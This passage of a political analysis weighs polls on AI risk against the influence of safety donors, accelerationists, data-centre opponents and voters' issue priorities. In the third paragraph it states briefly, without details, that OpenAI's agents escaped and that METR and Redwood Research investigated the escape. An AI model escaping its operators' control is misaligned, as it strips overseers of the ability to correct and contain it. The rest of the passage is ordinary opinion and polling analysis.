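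Agreeing with a statement in a poll is very different from joining a movement. About 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election, and 64 percent of that is 96 million. Even if effective altruism had ten times as many members as answered its survey, there would be more than 5,000 worried voters for each member. Most of those voters have probably never considered the welfare of people in distant centuries, and might reject the idea if they heard it. When Rethink Priorities polled 4,890 American adults in 2024, it rightly treated awareness of effective altruism and views on particular causes as separate subjects. Accelerationists likewise can't count everyone who hopes for an AI-designed medicine as a supporter.

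Much of the worry about AI may have nothing to do with the safety donors. Someone who fears losing an accounting job can see what AI does at work without reading a grant-funded report. Residents who oppose a data centre are usually concerned about electricity bills, water and noise. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. Some of the anger is directed at the safety camp's own members. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their inventions could cause extinction. That description fits several people who fund or run AI safety work better than it fits Andreessen, who says there is little to fear.

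The donors' influence on politicians is easier to trace. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger, according to Mowshowitz. Tallinn has long supported MIRI, so his money helped sustain the people whose argument persuaded Casar. Among voters, the influence of funded research is hard to separate from that of real events. OpenAI's agents would have escaped without any philanthropist, but METR and Redwood Research, which both depend on donors, wrote the long investigation of the escape. Measuring the research's separate effect would require comparing people who saw the funded work with similar people who didn't, and no such comparison appears to exist.

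Voters also worry about AI more than they vote on it. Shor ranked it 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after the week following Coxon's resignation, when its importance rose as much as it had in the whole previous year. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI may threaten humanity and still choose a senator because of rent or medical bills. As long as people vote this way, a legislator can ignore an 80 percent majority at little risk, and organised money from either camp can have more influence. But AI ranked about level with crime, which few politicians think they can ignore.
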